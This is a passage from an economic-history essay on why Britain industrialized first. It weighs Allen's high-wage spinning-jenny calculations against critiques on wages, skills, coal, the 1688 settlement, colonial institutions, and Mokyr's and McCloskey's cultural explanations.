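Cheap coal had a similar effect. Suppose an early steam engine burns 1,000 tons of coal a year and replaces horses that cost £500 a year. At a mine where coal costs 5 shillings a ton, the fuel costs £250 and the engine may be worth buying. In a town where coal costs 20 shillings a ton, the fuel alone costs £1,000. If engineers cut the engine's consumption to 250 tons, the fuel in the town costs £250, the same as the old engine's fuel at the mine.

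### The return on a spinning jenny

Allen's main example is the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves, an illiterate handloom weaver in Lancashire, built in the mid-1760s. A woman at a spinning wheel drew out and twisted one thread at a time. The jenny used one wheel to turn a row of spindles, and a sliding bar drew out all the threads together. Allen considers the idea unremarkable because many people had thought of spinning by machine. The hard part was getting the mechanism to work, which took Hargreaves about three years and probably cost no more than £500.

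A spinning wheel rarely cost more than a shilling. Allen prices a 24-spindle jenny at 70 shillings, half the price of a larger workshop model. In his central case, a woman spins at home for 40 percent of her time on 250 days a year, the equivalent of 100 full days. The jenny triples what she spins in an hour, so she can make the same amount of yarn in 33 days and save 67. It lasts ten years, and maintenance costs a tenth of its price each year. The rate of return r solves

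J = Σ (wΔL − m)/(1 + r)ᵗ, for t = 1 to 10

where J is the jenny's price, w the daily wage, ΔL the days of labor saved each year and m the yearly maintenance.

| | England (pence) | France (sous) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the jenny | 840 | 2,800 |
| Wage for a full day | 6.25 | 9 |
| Labor saved a year | 417 | 600 |
| Maintenance a year | 84 | 280 |
| Net saving a year | 333 | 320 |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

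The jenny cost 134 days' wages in England and 311 in France. Allen calculates the return on buying one under different assumptions about how much of the day a spinner worked and how much faster the jenny made her. The return ranges from 12 to 59 percent in England. In France it reaches 15 percent, about what other investments returned, only in the most favorable case. An English spinner therefore had good reason to buy a jenny, and a French spinner did not. For India his central estimate is −5.2 percent, but this is much less certain because he had no Indian price for a jenny and assumed that women earned half as much as male laborers.

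Britain had about 20,000 jennies in 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-aided factories. French manufacturers knew about the machine. John Holker, an English exile who inspected factories for the French government, sent his son to Lancashire to get a jenny in 1771, and the government promoted copies.

Allen also cites Hargreaves's life as evidence against explanations based on property rights or the Enlightenment. Mobs repeatedly destroyed his jennies, he failed to enforce his patent, and he had no contact with scientists. His case is a good reason not to assume that all inventors had the same background, but one case can't establish what other inventors needed.

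### How the machines came to pay elsewhere

British users kept improving the jenny. The first had 12 spindles, cottage jennies soon had 24 as standard, and by the 1780s workshop jennies commonly had 80. Samuel Crompton made the mule by combining the jenny with the rollers from Richard Arkwright's water frame, another spinning machine of the 1760s. By 1850 the mule was profitable in many countries where the jenny had not been.

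By Allen's formula, halving the jenny's price and maintenance, with nothing else changed, would have raised the French return from 2.5 to about 31 percent, enough to make it worth buying. A poor country could therefore skip the early machines and adopt a later one as soon as it became profitable. But someone first had to use the early versions, which looked unprofitable, long enough to improve them, and in Allen's account only the British had a reason to do so.

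He goes too far in claiming that the path to the mule would never have existed without a country like eighteenth-century Britain. Inventors had already spent heavily on roller spinning in the 1740s, and the French government paid for advanced machines, including an automatic loom, that had no commercial use at the time. High wages made the route through the jenny profitable, but it's hard to know that no other route existed.

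### Whether the jenny would have paid in France

In *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* (2011), Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese object to the assumption that a spinner with a jenny makes the same amount of yarn as before, because she would then leave an expensive machine idle for 332 days a year. They assume instead that she keeps working 100 days a year and spins three times as much. The extra yarn would have taken 200 days on a wheel, at 6.25 pence a day, so the yearly gain in England is 1,250 pence rather than 417. The return rises to 139 percent in England and 53.5 percent in France. If the jenny was profitable in both countries, wages can't explain why only the English bought it.

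The economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016) also suggests, in the survey *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, that working hours may be the weakest part of the jenny argument. Allen at first defended his assumption by arguing that spinners worked only as much as they needed to reach a target level of consumption. He later accepted that the critics' version was more realistic, but replied that it left out part of the work. Workers also had to clean the cotton and card it (comb it into loose strands) before spinning, and wind the finished yarn afterwards, all without the jenny.

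The omission has a large effect. By Allen's own figures, a pound of cotton yarn took 2.07 days of work, and only one of those days was spinning. A jenny that tripled the speed of spinning would cut the total to 1.40 days, so 100 days of work would produce 48 percent more yarn rather than 200 percent more. The last row of the table is a rough calculation on this basis, with the price of yarn held constant.

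| Assumption | Return in England | Return in France |
|---|---|---|
| Same yarn, fewer days (Allen) | 38% | 2.5% |
| Same days, three times the yarn (Gragnolati and colleagues) | 139% | 53.5% |
| Same days, including the other tasks | about 22% | Recovers about half the purchase price |

This agrees with Allen's revised finding that the jenny was profitable in England but not in France. It also makes the argument depend on spinners or their families doing all the other tasks by hand at the old speed. A French household that could buy carded cotton cheaply, or use children's spare time for carding, would have come closer to the critics' result.

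### What builders and spinners earned

The calculation depends on accurate wage data. In 2017 the historian Judy Stephenson challenged the wage series for London building workers, which historians use as a standard measure of English wages. She argued that the recorded rates were what contractors charged their clients rather than what workers were paid. From one contractor's records she concluded that London workers earned as much as 30 percent less than the series shows.

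Allen replies that his craftsmen's wages match what the same contractor paid master craftsmen. Journeymen earned 15 percent less, so averaging the two groups lowers the series by about 8 percent. A similar adjustment lowers his estimate of laborers' wages by 17 percent. He adds that most building workers were paid by the piece and may have earned more than these daily rates by working faster.

Even cutting English wages by the full 30 percent would not remove the incentive to mechanize. Equipment would have been cheaper too, because workers built the machines and workshops. Allen gives wages half the weight in the price of capital goods, so the cut would reduce the largest gap with France from 2.5 to about 2.1. The cut would matter much more for claims about how well English workers lived.

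Allen points to other signs that the English lived well. Wheat rose from 20 to 62.5 percent of English bread consumption between 1688 and 1764, replacing cheaper grains, and Englishmen were among the tallest in the world. These facts are evidence that average living standards were high, but the women who spun for a living could still have been poorly paid.

In *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider argue that spinners earned less than Allen claims. They collected 4,283 observations of spinners' wages and found that around 1750 most were below the 8 pence a day that Allen assigns to a hardworking full-time spinner. Allen's figures came largely from social commentators, whom Humphries and Schneider distrust. After adjusting for the fiber and the type of worker, they find that commentators reported higher wages for children than account books record for adult women.

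Allen replies that the typical spinner worked only 40 percent of full time. Forty percent of 8 pence is 3.2 pence, which is close to the average in Humphries and Schneider's data after 1730. He also objects that many of their productivity records come from spinning schools and poor relief, where the workers were learners or people who could not support themselves. Humphries and Schneider answer that such workers were a normal part of the trade and many spinners worked full days whenever they could get fiber.

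Allen's original formula multiplies the daily wage by the number of days worked, so the jenny's return depends on a woman's yearly earnings from spinning. The dispute over hours therefore matters less to the return than it seems. A spinner who worked 100 full days at 8 pence a day and one who worked 250 full days at 3.2 pence both earned 800 pence, and the jenny would have returned about 53 percent to either. The case for the jenny is much weaker if spinners had both low wages and irregular work. At 3.2 pence a day for only 100 full days, the return is about 9 percent, less than other investments paid.

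Evidence on how fast women spun is thin. Both sides rely on the same footnote in an 1823 history of cotton by Richard Guest, which gives the cost of spinning a pound of cotton in 1760 as 9 pence. Allen divides this by what women earned in a day as servants and gets about a pound of yarn a day. Humphries and Schneider use Guest's figures for the number of workers and the length of the job, and get 0.57 pounds a day. They also cite records from Thomas Jefferson's plantation, where enslaved women working all the daylight hours spun about half a pound of cotton a day.

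Humphries and Schneider's strongest evidence is a set of 2,187 prices that merchants paid spinners for each pound they spun, which show no significant trend over time and no jump around 1760, just before the jenny. The price per pound determined how much a merchant could save with a machine. Allen (2015), in *The high wage economy and the industrial revolution*, had argued that a rise in women's wages around 1700 made spinning machinery much more profitable. His wage series also peaked at 12 pence a day in the early 1770s, but he left that figure out of his 2018 reply.

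Spinning could have expanded without higher pay because merchants kept finding new spinners in more distant villages. Merchants could also agree with each other on what to pay, as the Suffolk masters did every year at the wool hall. Allen thinks such collusion was unusual and describes 60 to 80 blanket makers competing for spinners around Witney in Oxfordshire. But those blanket makers belonged to a chartered company that helped them resist wage increases for journeymen.

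The absence of a wage boom is evidence against the idea that rising labor costs prompted the inventions of the 1760s. It is weaker evidence against the comparison with France, since English spinning could have been expensive for decades before anyone built a working machine. Humphries and Schneider's evidence is British, and they point out that testing the comparison would require records of French spinners' actual pay.

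### Low wages, skilled mechanics and coal

Differences within England are another problem for Allen's argument. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) statistically compare possible causes of industrial growth across English counties between the 1760s and 1830s. Industry grew in areas that began with low wages and many skilled mechanics. Literacy, banks and nearby coal explain little of this growth. In an earlier version of the paper, the sample is 41 counties and the outcome is the growth of the textile industry.

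These results don't directly refute a comparison between countries. Once the machines existed, a mill owner could set up in whichever English county had the cheapest labor, even if all English labor was expensive by French standards. But the buyers in Allen's jenny calculation were women working at home, who couldn't easily move. On his reasoning, jennies should have spread first in the south, where English wages were highest, but they spread first in the northwest.

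The county results are strongest for textiles. But much of that industry was concentrated in a few neighboring northern counties, so the 41 counties provide fewer than 41 independent cases. Skill and industry could also have reinforced each other before the 1760s, since a district that already made watches and tools would attract more people who could make them.

Skilled mechanics matter because Hargreaves's problem was largely getting parts to work together. French mechanics might understand a jenny but take longer to build and repair it, which would raise its price. In Allen's calculation, a high machine price has much the same effect as a low spinner's wage, so skills could account for part of the difference he attributes to wages. Mokyr (2021) identifies apprenticeship, and the institutions that made it work, as the main source of British technical skill.

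Bruno Caprettini, Alex Trew and Hans-Joachim Voth found more direct support for the effect of scarce labor. Military recruitment took more men from some parts of England than others, and places with heavier recruitment adopted more labor-saving machines. Recruiters might have favored places that were already changing, so the researchers used how easily warships could reach each stretch of coast to isolate differences in naval recruitment unrelated to local industry. Labor shortages were only weakly connected with the adoption of machines that did not save labor, and their effect on labor-saving machines was larger where skilled workers were plentiful.

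This suggests that Allen may have identified one part of the cause and Kelly and colleagues another. Scarce labor gives people a reason to want a machine, and skilled mechanics let them get one that works. But the study measures the adoption of machines, not their invention, and a farmer who lost his laborers to the navy could buy a machine that someone else had invented.

The evidence on coal also depends on the place and period. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke compared the growth of European cities at different distances from coalfields. Because mining may have developed in places that would have grown anyway, they used the location of Carboniferous rocks, where coal is most likely to occur, to predict access to coal. Cities near coal grew faster from 1800 onward, and the researchers attribute at least 60 percent of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900 to coal.

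Kelly and colleagues find little effect from coal partly because they study textiles before the 1840s. People turned the first spinning jennies by hand, and water drove Arkwright's early mills. Kishtainy (2025) reports in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. Cheap coal therefore explains the later growth of industrial cities and the falling importance of land better than it explains the first spinning machines. Pomeranz's claim that coal kept British growth from stalling fits this timing.

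### Scarce labor, large populations and large markets

In the population–ideas model, more people have more ideas. Allen's account implies that a populous country may have many people who could invent a spinning jenny but none with a reason to do so. In the mid-eighteenth century, Bengal produced about 85 million pounds of cotton yarn and cloth a year without spinning machines, while Britain imported about 3 million pounds of raw cotton. If Bengal's spinners would have lost money on a jenny, having more spinners would not have given anyone there a reason to invent one.

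However, a larger market makes a profitable machine more valuable. Allen points out that the total gain from an invention is the saving on each pound of yarn multiplied by the number of pounds produced. He uses this to explain why the Dutch, who also had high wages but had no cotton industry, did not invent the jenny.

The two effects can nearly cancel out. Suppose 1,000 English spinners are in the position Allen describes and could earn 15 percent on their money elsewhere. A jenny costs each of them 251 pence a year, including maintenance, and saves 417, so together they gain about £690 a year. If the population doubles on the same land and the exponent on labor is 2/3, wages fall by 21 percent and each jenny saves only 331 pence. There are then twice as many spinners, but each gains less than half as much, so the total falls slightly, to about £660.

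In Kremer's model, though, population usually grows because technology has improved, which also keeps income from falling. If wages stay at 6.25 pence while the number of spinners doubles, the total gain from a labor-saving machine doubles too. Population growth therefore discourages labor-saving inventions only when it pushes wages down, as Allen's critics could say it did in eighteenth-century China. Where technology keeps up with population, a larger population means more potential inventors and customers.

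High wages alone were not enough to bring about mechanized spinning. English wages rose substantially after the Black Death, but this did not lead to a spinning machine. Allen can reply that wages relative to the cost of capital were still much lower than they became in the eighteenth century, but knowledge and skills had also improved by then. The price argument can explain why Hargreaves's contemporaries found a jenny worth building, but not how they had become able to build it.

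Allen's theory also includes a feedback loop that does not depend on population. High wages encourage firms to adopt machines, the machines raise output per worker, and higher output eventually raises wages, which makes the next machine profitable. This could produce a phase change in a country of any size with a large enough market. The early decades fit this pattern imperfectly, since Kishtainy cites Allen's finding that British wages stagnated while output per worker rose, and caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Kelly and colleagues find instead that real wages rose sharply in the industrializing north and fell in the south, so the feedback may have started in the industrial districts before it appeared in national averages.

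The size of a market also depends on what people can afford. France had about three times Britain's population, but Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The spinning jenny and the guillotine*, argue that it had too few customers for machine-spun cotton. A jenny was profitable only if sales grew enough to cover its price. England had a large and fairly prosperous middle class that could buy the extra cloth, while French incomes were lower and more concentrated among the rich. In their explanation, relative wages still affect whether a machine is worth buying, but so does the number of people who can afford cotton, which matters more than total population.

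## Parliament, property rights and colonial institutions

A machine is worth buying or inventing only if the owner expects to keep what it earns. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that England's rulers could not credibly promise this until the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and limited what the Crown could do without Parliament's consent. In their account, these limits made property more secure, which allowed first the government and then private businesses to borrow cheaply. Other economists have tested this argument using interest rates and land prices. A related argument about Europe's former colonies directly concerns population, because the places that were most crowded in 1500 tend to be poorer today.

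### Why lenders did not trust the Crown

The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, were usually short of money. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London at 10 percent for one year. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London. The Crown also sold monopolies in trades such as soap and starch, which could ruin existing firms, and it dismissed judges who ruled against it.

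A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, but that reason is weakest when he most needs money. Suppose he owes £100,000, and a good reputation would save him £15,000 a year on future loans. If he discounts the future by 5 percent a year, his reputation is worth £300,000 and he repays. If a war threatens his throne and he discounts the future by 25 percent, his reputation is worth only £60,000 and he keeps the money. Lenders charge higher interest to allow for this. To earn 5 percent on average despite a one-in-ten chance of losing everything within the year, they have to charge about 17 percent.

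After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer remove judges at will. Parliament represented people with property, who had little reason to approve a default, and it voted enough taxes that the Crown had less reason to seize property. Parliament could not easily become a threat to property itself, because only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could approve it, and independent courts could rule against either.

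The main evidence is the growth of government borrowing.

| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6–30% (short-term only) |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | 5.6 | 51.4 | 3% (1731) |

Government debt rose from 2 or 3 percent of national income to about 40 percent in nine years. Heavier borrowing normally pushes interest rates up, but rates fell, so North and Weingast infer that lenders saw much less risk.

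### Interest rates and land prices

Interest rates fell slowly, however. The government's first large long-term loan, in 1693, cost 14 percent, at least three times what the Dutch were paying around the time of the Revolution. In 2006 the economists Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after 1688. The rates rose during wars and moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than some European countries that protected property less. Lenders may have been waiting to see whether the new settlement would last, but if so, its effects are hard to separate from those of peace and cheaper credit across Europe.

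The interest rate the government paid also depended on the design of the loan. In March 1694, under the same constitution, it agreed to pay 14 percent on one loan and only 8 percent on another. Subscribers to the 8 percent loan could form the Bank of England, a privilege that was itself worth money.

Interest rates on government debt reflect the risk of lending to the government, which can differ from the risk of owning a farm or a workshop. In 1996 Gregory Clark used returns on English farmland to test whether private property became safer after 1688. If a farm rents for £5 a year and buyers want a return of 5 percent, it sells for £100. If they also fear a 2 percent chance each year that someone will seize it, they want about 7 percent, and the price falls to £71. Removing that fear in 1688 would have raised land prices by 40 percent relative to rents. Clark found no such change and concluded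 that private property in England had been secure since at least 1600.

Clark's test is more relevant to growth than the test on government debt, but it covers farmland, the kind of property that the Stuarts threatened least. Most of North and Weingast's examples involve loans, monopolies and goods, so a soap maker could have been at risk while a farmer was safe. But even soap makers had gained some protection before 1688. Parliament outlawed most monopolies in 1624, and in 1641 it abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that had helped the Crown get around such laws.

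### From public credit to invention

For 1688 to have helped cause the Industrial Revolution, cheaper public credit had to lead to more private investment, and that investment to new machines. Some evidence supports the first link. Yearly trading in short-dated securities rose from about £300,000 in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s, and London had about 25 banks by the 1720s. North and Weingast acknowledge that the data on general economic activity are too sparse for a major test, and their evidence does not go beyond capital markets.

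The link to invention is much weaker. James Hargreaves probably spent no more than £500 developing the spinning jenny, so he hardly needed a national securities market. The number of banks outside London rose from at most a dozen in 1750 to 120 in 1784 and 370 in 1800. Most therefore opened after the first spinning machines, and growing industry may have created the demand for them. Government borrowing, much of which paid for wars, could also have drawn savings away from industry. North and Weingast themselves cite the economist Jeffrey Williamson's finding that British growth rose substantially only after the wars with France ended in 1815.

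The timing is also a problem, because English productivity probably began to grow around 1600. North and Weingast accept that the economy was already expanding before 1688 and argue that growth could not have continued without the new constitution. They also admit that older English law might eventually have restrained the Stuarts, although they think success would have come more slowly. The claim that the constitution sustained growth fits the dates better than the claim that it started growth, but it is harder to test because it depends on what would have happened if James II had kept his throne.

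Economic change may also have helped cause the Glorious Revolution of 1688. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) argues that commercial farming had created a class of landowners who did not depend on royal favors, and that the Revolution resulted from this change rather than from clever constitutional design. If so, a more secure Parliament was partly a result of growth.

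### Atlantic trade and the monasteries' land

Trade across the Atlantic may have strengthened Parliament in a similar way. In *The Rise of Europe* (2005), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found that Western Europe's growth after 1500 came largely from the countries that traded across the Atlantic: Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain. They argue that this trade brought in profits and also changed political institutions. Where rulers' power was already significantly limited in 1500, as in England and the Netherlands, the trade enriched merchants, who then demanded further limits. In Spain and Portugal the Crown kept much more control over the trade, and merchants gained less power.

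This helps explain why opponents of the Stuarts were strong enough to win. But the comparison depends heavily on five countries, and the two successful ones shared other traits besides weak monarchs, including high wages. England also founded its first lasting American colony only in 1607, so colonial trade probably came too late to start the growth that began around 1600, though it could have sustained it.

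Land ownership had changed earlier, when Henry VIII's government closed England's monasteries in the 1530s, seized their land and later sold much of it. In 2021 Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer compared parishes by how much income monasteries had received there in 1535. Parishes with more monastic income later had more textile mills, a larger share of people working outside farming, and more holders of agricultural patents. Landowners there were also more likely to enclose land, replacing shared rights with individual ownership. The monasteries had rarely sold land, but the new owners could sell it, combine holdings or change how tenants farmed.

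Because all these parishes were under the same Parliament, differences in national law can't explain the result. But monks did not choose their sites at random. Places with good pasture and fast streams would have suited both a medieval abbey and a later textile mill, and researchers can adjust only for the parish features they can measure.

The finding fits poorly with a theory based on secure property, since the sales followed one of the largest confiscations in English history. If the sales promoted growth, they did so by making land easier to trade and reorganize. In that case, who owns property and what they may do with it could matter as much as whether the government might take it.

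### Crowded colonies in 1500 and income today

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002), in *Reversal of Fortune*, studied what happened when Europeans imposed new institutions on other continents. For 91 former colonies, they divided the population in 1500 by the area of arable land, using the same atlas by McEvedy and Jones on which Kremer relied. They then compared density with income per person in 1995:

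log income in 1995 = constant − 0.38 × log density in 1500

A place that was twice as crowded in 1500 therefore tends to be about 23 percent poorer today. Bolivia, for example, was seven times as densely populated as Argentina. By the formula, it should now be about half as rich, and it is about a third as rich. Density in 1500 accounts for 34 percent of the variation in income.

The share of people living in towns, which "Reversal of Fortune" treats as a better sign of early prosperity, gives a similar result for 41 colonies. Colonies whose urban share was 10 percentage points higher in 1500 have less than half the income today. Colonies that were relatively rich in 1500, such as Mexico and India, have therefore tended to fall behind ones that were relatively poor, such as the future United States. The slope for density is still −0.32 without the United States, Canada, Australia and New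 Zealand, and it changes little after adjusting for climate or distance from the equator.

"Reversal of Fortune" explains the reversal by what colonizers could gain. Where many people lived, Europeans could force them to work in mines and on plantations, or take over an existing tax system. Where few people lived, more Europeans settled, and they demanded secure property and limits on government for themselves. In 1536 a Spanish expedition founded Buenos Aires but could not enslave enough local people to grow its food. The colonists abandoned the town and moved up the river to Asunción, where the denser population made this possible.

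Most of the reversal happened between about 1750 and 1850. In 1750 India still had more industrial output per person than the future United States, at 7 against 4 on an index where Britain in 1900 is 100. This timing counts against explanations based on early plunder or disease, which would have had their effects sooner. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a small elite could run plantations profitably, but that industry needed investment from people outside the elite. Those people feared that the elite would seize their gains, and the elite feared that these new investors would become powerful. This is an institutional threshold, because the new techniques were of little use to people who could not safely invest in them.

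The paper tests this by measuring how much each country gained as British industry grew. Its estimate implies that better limits on rulers should have raised American industrial output per person by 78 index points more than India's between 1800 and 1913. The actual difference was 121 points. But the data cover only eight former colonies, and every country under colonial rule automatically receives the lowest score for institutions. India's low score could therefore stand for anything about British rule that held back its industry, including trade policy.

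### What the reversal means for the population–ideas model

Acemoglu and colleagues write that their results cast doubt on the general claim that dense populations encourage ideas and growth. But among countries that Europeans never colonized, including those in Europe, the relationship is the opposite, and the places that were denser and more urban in 1500 are richer today. Density was therefore harmful only in combination with colonial rule. Kremer also never claimed that denser countries would be richer.

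The colonies count against his expectation that institutional differences would average out over time, because large colonial populations attracted the institutions that made it hardest for most people to invest or invent. A model that multiplied population by a fixed number of ideas per person would have overestimated what Mexico or India could contribute after 1750.

The study explains less about why Britain industrialized first. It takes British industry as given and examines which colonies could copy it. The main sample excludes China because it was never a formal colony.

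### Disputes over the colonial data

*The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) challenges both measures of early prosperity. Using urban data for more places, it finds that early urbanization is associated with slightly higher income today, although the relationship is not statistically significant. It also argues that the original density figures do not properly measure people per unit of arable land.

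The 2002 paper includes checks that partly answer this. Using arable land in 1995 instead gives a density slope of −0.41, and the urban result holds under the least favorable combination of assumptions. But arable land in 1995 includes land cleared after 1500, so it can't establish how crowded places were in 1500. The urban result was also already the more fragile of the two, since without the four main settler countries its slope falls from −0.078 to −0.046 and is only marginally significant.

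Rich countries can afford better institutions, so a link between institutions and income doesn't show which caused the other. To deal with this, Acemoglu and colleagues use the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in each colony. Europeans settled less where more of them died, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that these death rates affect income today only through institutions. Once they account for institutions in this way, the slope on population density shrinks to about −0.1 and is no longer distinguishable from zero, as we would expect if density mattered only through its effect on institutions.

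In 2012 the economist David Albouy objected that the earlier study of these death rates by Acemoglu and his coauthors used figures from other countries for 36 of its 64 countries, and that some figures came from soldiers on campaign, who died at much higher rates than soldiers in barracks. Acemoglu and his coauthors replied that their result holds if they cap the most extreme death rates. Capping addresses the concern about a few very high figures better than the concern about figures taken from other countries.

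In 2014, Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Louis Putterman followed people instead of places. They confirmed the reversal for territories, but found that the descendants of societies that were more advanced in 1500 tend to be richer today, wherever they now live. Acemoglu and colleagues had already reported that the racial composition of the former colonies did not explain the reversal. The two views are partly compatible, since settlers brought laws and political expectations as well as skills.

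Capital as Power's *The ‘Reversal of Fortune’* attributes the pattern to land instead. When export prices improved in the nineteenth century, Australia could bring new land into production, while crowded Egypt could not. This explanation is plausible for countries that grew rich by exporting wool or wheat. It fits less well for the United States, because farm output per person there rose by about 30 percent between 1840 and 1900 while manufacturing output per person rose more than fourfold.

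### Old property rights and new inventions

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey objects to giving property rights a central role. In *Institutions Matter, But Not as Much as Neo-institutionalists Believe* (2021), she argues that English property and contract law was well established before Edward I became king in 1272, and that land has been secure in most societies. In her view, secure property rights are therefore too old and common to explain growth that was new and, at first, rare. She compares good institutions to oxygen, which people need to live but which doesn't explain what they do with their lives.

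She also argues that better use of existing resources yields too little. Enclosure raised English national income by about 2 percent, and she calculates that it would take 1,500 gains of that size to produce the roughly 3,000 percent rise in income per person since 1776. But successive gains multiply, so about 170 would be enough, and about 30 would account for the 80 percent rise in British output per person between the 1750s and the 1850s. Thirty such reforms is still a great many, but her argument is stronger against the claim that institutions explain modern wealth than against the claim that they explain Britain's early lead.

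McCloskey objects partly to how economists define institutions. In *Why Neo-Institutionalism Can't Explain the Modern World* (2010), she criticizes North for treating them as constraints on people who otherwise pursue their own interests. Laws and customs also express what people value, and values can change quickly while the formal rules stay the same. She attributes modern growth to a change of this kind, in how people regarded merchants and inventors.

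Joel Mokyr accepts that secure property was not enough, but he thinks institutions do more than protect it. In a reply that McCloskey quotes, he points out that larger markets increased competition and made training apprentices more worthwhile. Training matters for her objection because skilled workers help create new techniques as well as use old ones. In Mokyr's broader account, institutions also affect whether talented people invent or seek privileges, and whether people who would lose from a machine can block it.

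McCloskey retells Mokyr's example of a German city council that voted in secret in the late sixteenth century to drown an inventor because his invention might cause unemployment. Secure ownership of his workshop would not have saved him. McCloskey agrees that permission to innovate despite such opposition was essential, and she is willing to call that permission an institution if the term is defined loosely. Her remaining disagreement with Mokyr is mostly about whether the permission came from new rules or new beliefs.

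The economist Mancur Olson thought politics explained why opponents of change grew weaker in Britain. As Mokyr and Nye (2007) describe his argument, the Civil Wars and the Glorious Revolution created a strong national government and one large jurisdiction, which weakened groups that lived by defending their share of existing wealth. A guild that could keep a machine out of its own town had much less power over a whole country.

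Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* similarly credits 1688 with removing vetoes that had held back growth for centuries. North and Weingast instead praise the settlement for adding vetoes, because the Crown, Parliament and the courts could each stop a seizure of property. Both can be right if it became harder to take a machine from its owner and easier to introduce one that other people disliked. But protecting property can also hinder the introduction of new machines. McCloskey argues that James Watt's patent, a form of property, kept others from improving the steam engine until it expired in 1800.

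People still opposed machines after 1688, and mobs destroyed Hargreaves's jennies, but the government increasingly took the inventors' side. In 1812 Parliament made breaking stocking frames, a kind of knitting machine, punishable by death. The effect of a larger population on invention depends partly on which side the government takes, because a country with more potential inventors also has more workers who earn their living from the old methods.

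## Books, patents and inventors as evidence of cultural change

Even when the government sides with inventors, innovation continues only if people want to invent and one invention leads to the next. Joel Mokyr and Deirdre McCloskey both attribute these conditions to changes in European beliefs. Mokyr focuses on how scholars and skilled craftsmen studied nature, and McCloskey on how ordinary people regarded business. Beliefs are harder to measure than wages, so researchers have looked for evidence of them in book titles, patents and inventors' careers.

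### Knowing why a technique works

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge describes how nature works, from everyday regularities such as the times of the tides to scientific laws. Prescriptive knowledge is instructions for making or doing something, such as a recipe for steel. He argues that before the Industrial Revolution people had plenty of instructions but seldom knew why they worked, so they had little idea how to improve a technique or where else to use it. Some wasted years on perpetual motion machines. An invention such as the mechanical clock led to a short wave of improvements, after which progress stopped.

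The Nobel Prize background paper gives a later example of the same problem. In the nineteenth century the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he couldn't explain why. His advice might have caught on sooner if he could have. The explanation depended partly on better instruments. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) points to Joseph Jackson Lister's microscope lens of 1830, which removed the blur and false colors of earlier microscopes and let researchers see bacteria clearly. Their discoveries then improved medical practice.

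Mokyr argues that exchanges of this kind became common and productive only in the eighteenth century. Before then, theory could make practice worse. Some shipbuilders and bridge builders assumed they could enlarge a design by multiplying every dimension by the same number. But a beam twice as long, wide and deep weighs eight times as much and has only four times the cross-section to carry the weight. Enlarged structures often failed before Galileo explained this in 1638. During what Mokyr calls the Industrial Enlightenment, scholars measured more precisely and tested their theories by experiment. Public lectures, encyclopedias and learned societies brought the results to people who made things.

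Feedback between science and craft does not guarantee endless growth. Suppose a 1 percent advance in science improves craft by a percent, and a 1 percent advance in craft improves science by b percent. The original advance then comes back as another ab percent of science, and later rounds add (ab)² percent, (ab)³ percent and so on. If ab is less than 1, the total is

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1/(1 − ab)

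If a and b are both 0.5, a 1 percent advance grows to 1.33 percent and then the process stops. Further advances require new discoveries, and a larger population can make more of them, so in this case the feedback works like an institutional multiplier. If ab is 1 or more, a single discovery sets off an endless series, which would be a phase change in the full sense. Mokyr says only that the loop "possibly diverges", which leaves both cases open.

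Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel economics prize for identifying the conditions that sustained growth requires. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a model in which firms keep displacing one another with better products. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) calls the winners fully deserving but objects to the committee's claim that they had explained innovation-driven growth, which it considers "not yet fully explained".

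### How theory and experiment improved the waterwheel

Waterwheels were a major source of power in the eighteenth century, and their builders had long improved them by trial and error. Mathematicians such as Antoine Parent and Leonhard Euler then tried to calculate how much power a wheel could take from a stream. According to the historian Terry Reynolds, their first predictions were usually wrong, because nobody yet had a full theory of moving water.

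The mathematicians' wrong predictions were still useful because their disagreements gave engineers specific questions to test, such as whether water drives a wheel better by its impact or by its weight. The English engineer John Smeaton and others built working models, changed one quantity at a time and measured the results, which helped the mathematicians correct their theory. Traditional wheels had captured about 30 to 40 percent of the water's energy. The best designs that came out of this work, some of them not until the nineteenth century, captured 60 to 80 percent.

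This case is nearly ideal for Mokyr's argument, since theory and practice corrected each other. But a historian looking for cooperation between science and craft will naturally find the industries where it worked, so testing whether it was typical requires a much larger set of cases.

### Respect for merchants and inventors

McCloskey's explanation is also cultural, but it gives science a smaller role. In *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) and later books, she argues that people in the Netherlands and then Britain stopped looking down on merchants, manufacturers and inventors, and began to think they deserved respect and the freedom to try new things. One of her examples is the word "honest", which in Shakespeare's time often meant honorable in the way a nobleman was. By Adam Smith's time it usually meant truthful and reliable, virtues a shopkeeper needs.

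Respect for trade and invention could affect growth by making ambitious young men more likely to go into trade, and by reducing support for people who want to ban a new machine because it takes their business. On this account, new ideas came from a very broad group, because a change in public opinion frees anyone to try something new.

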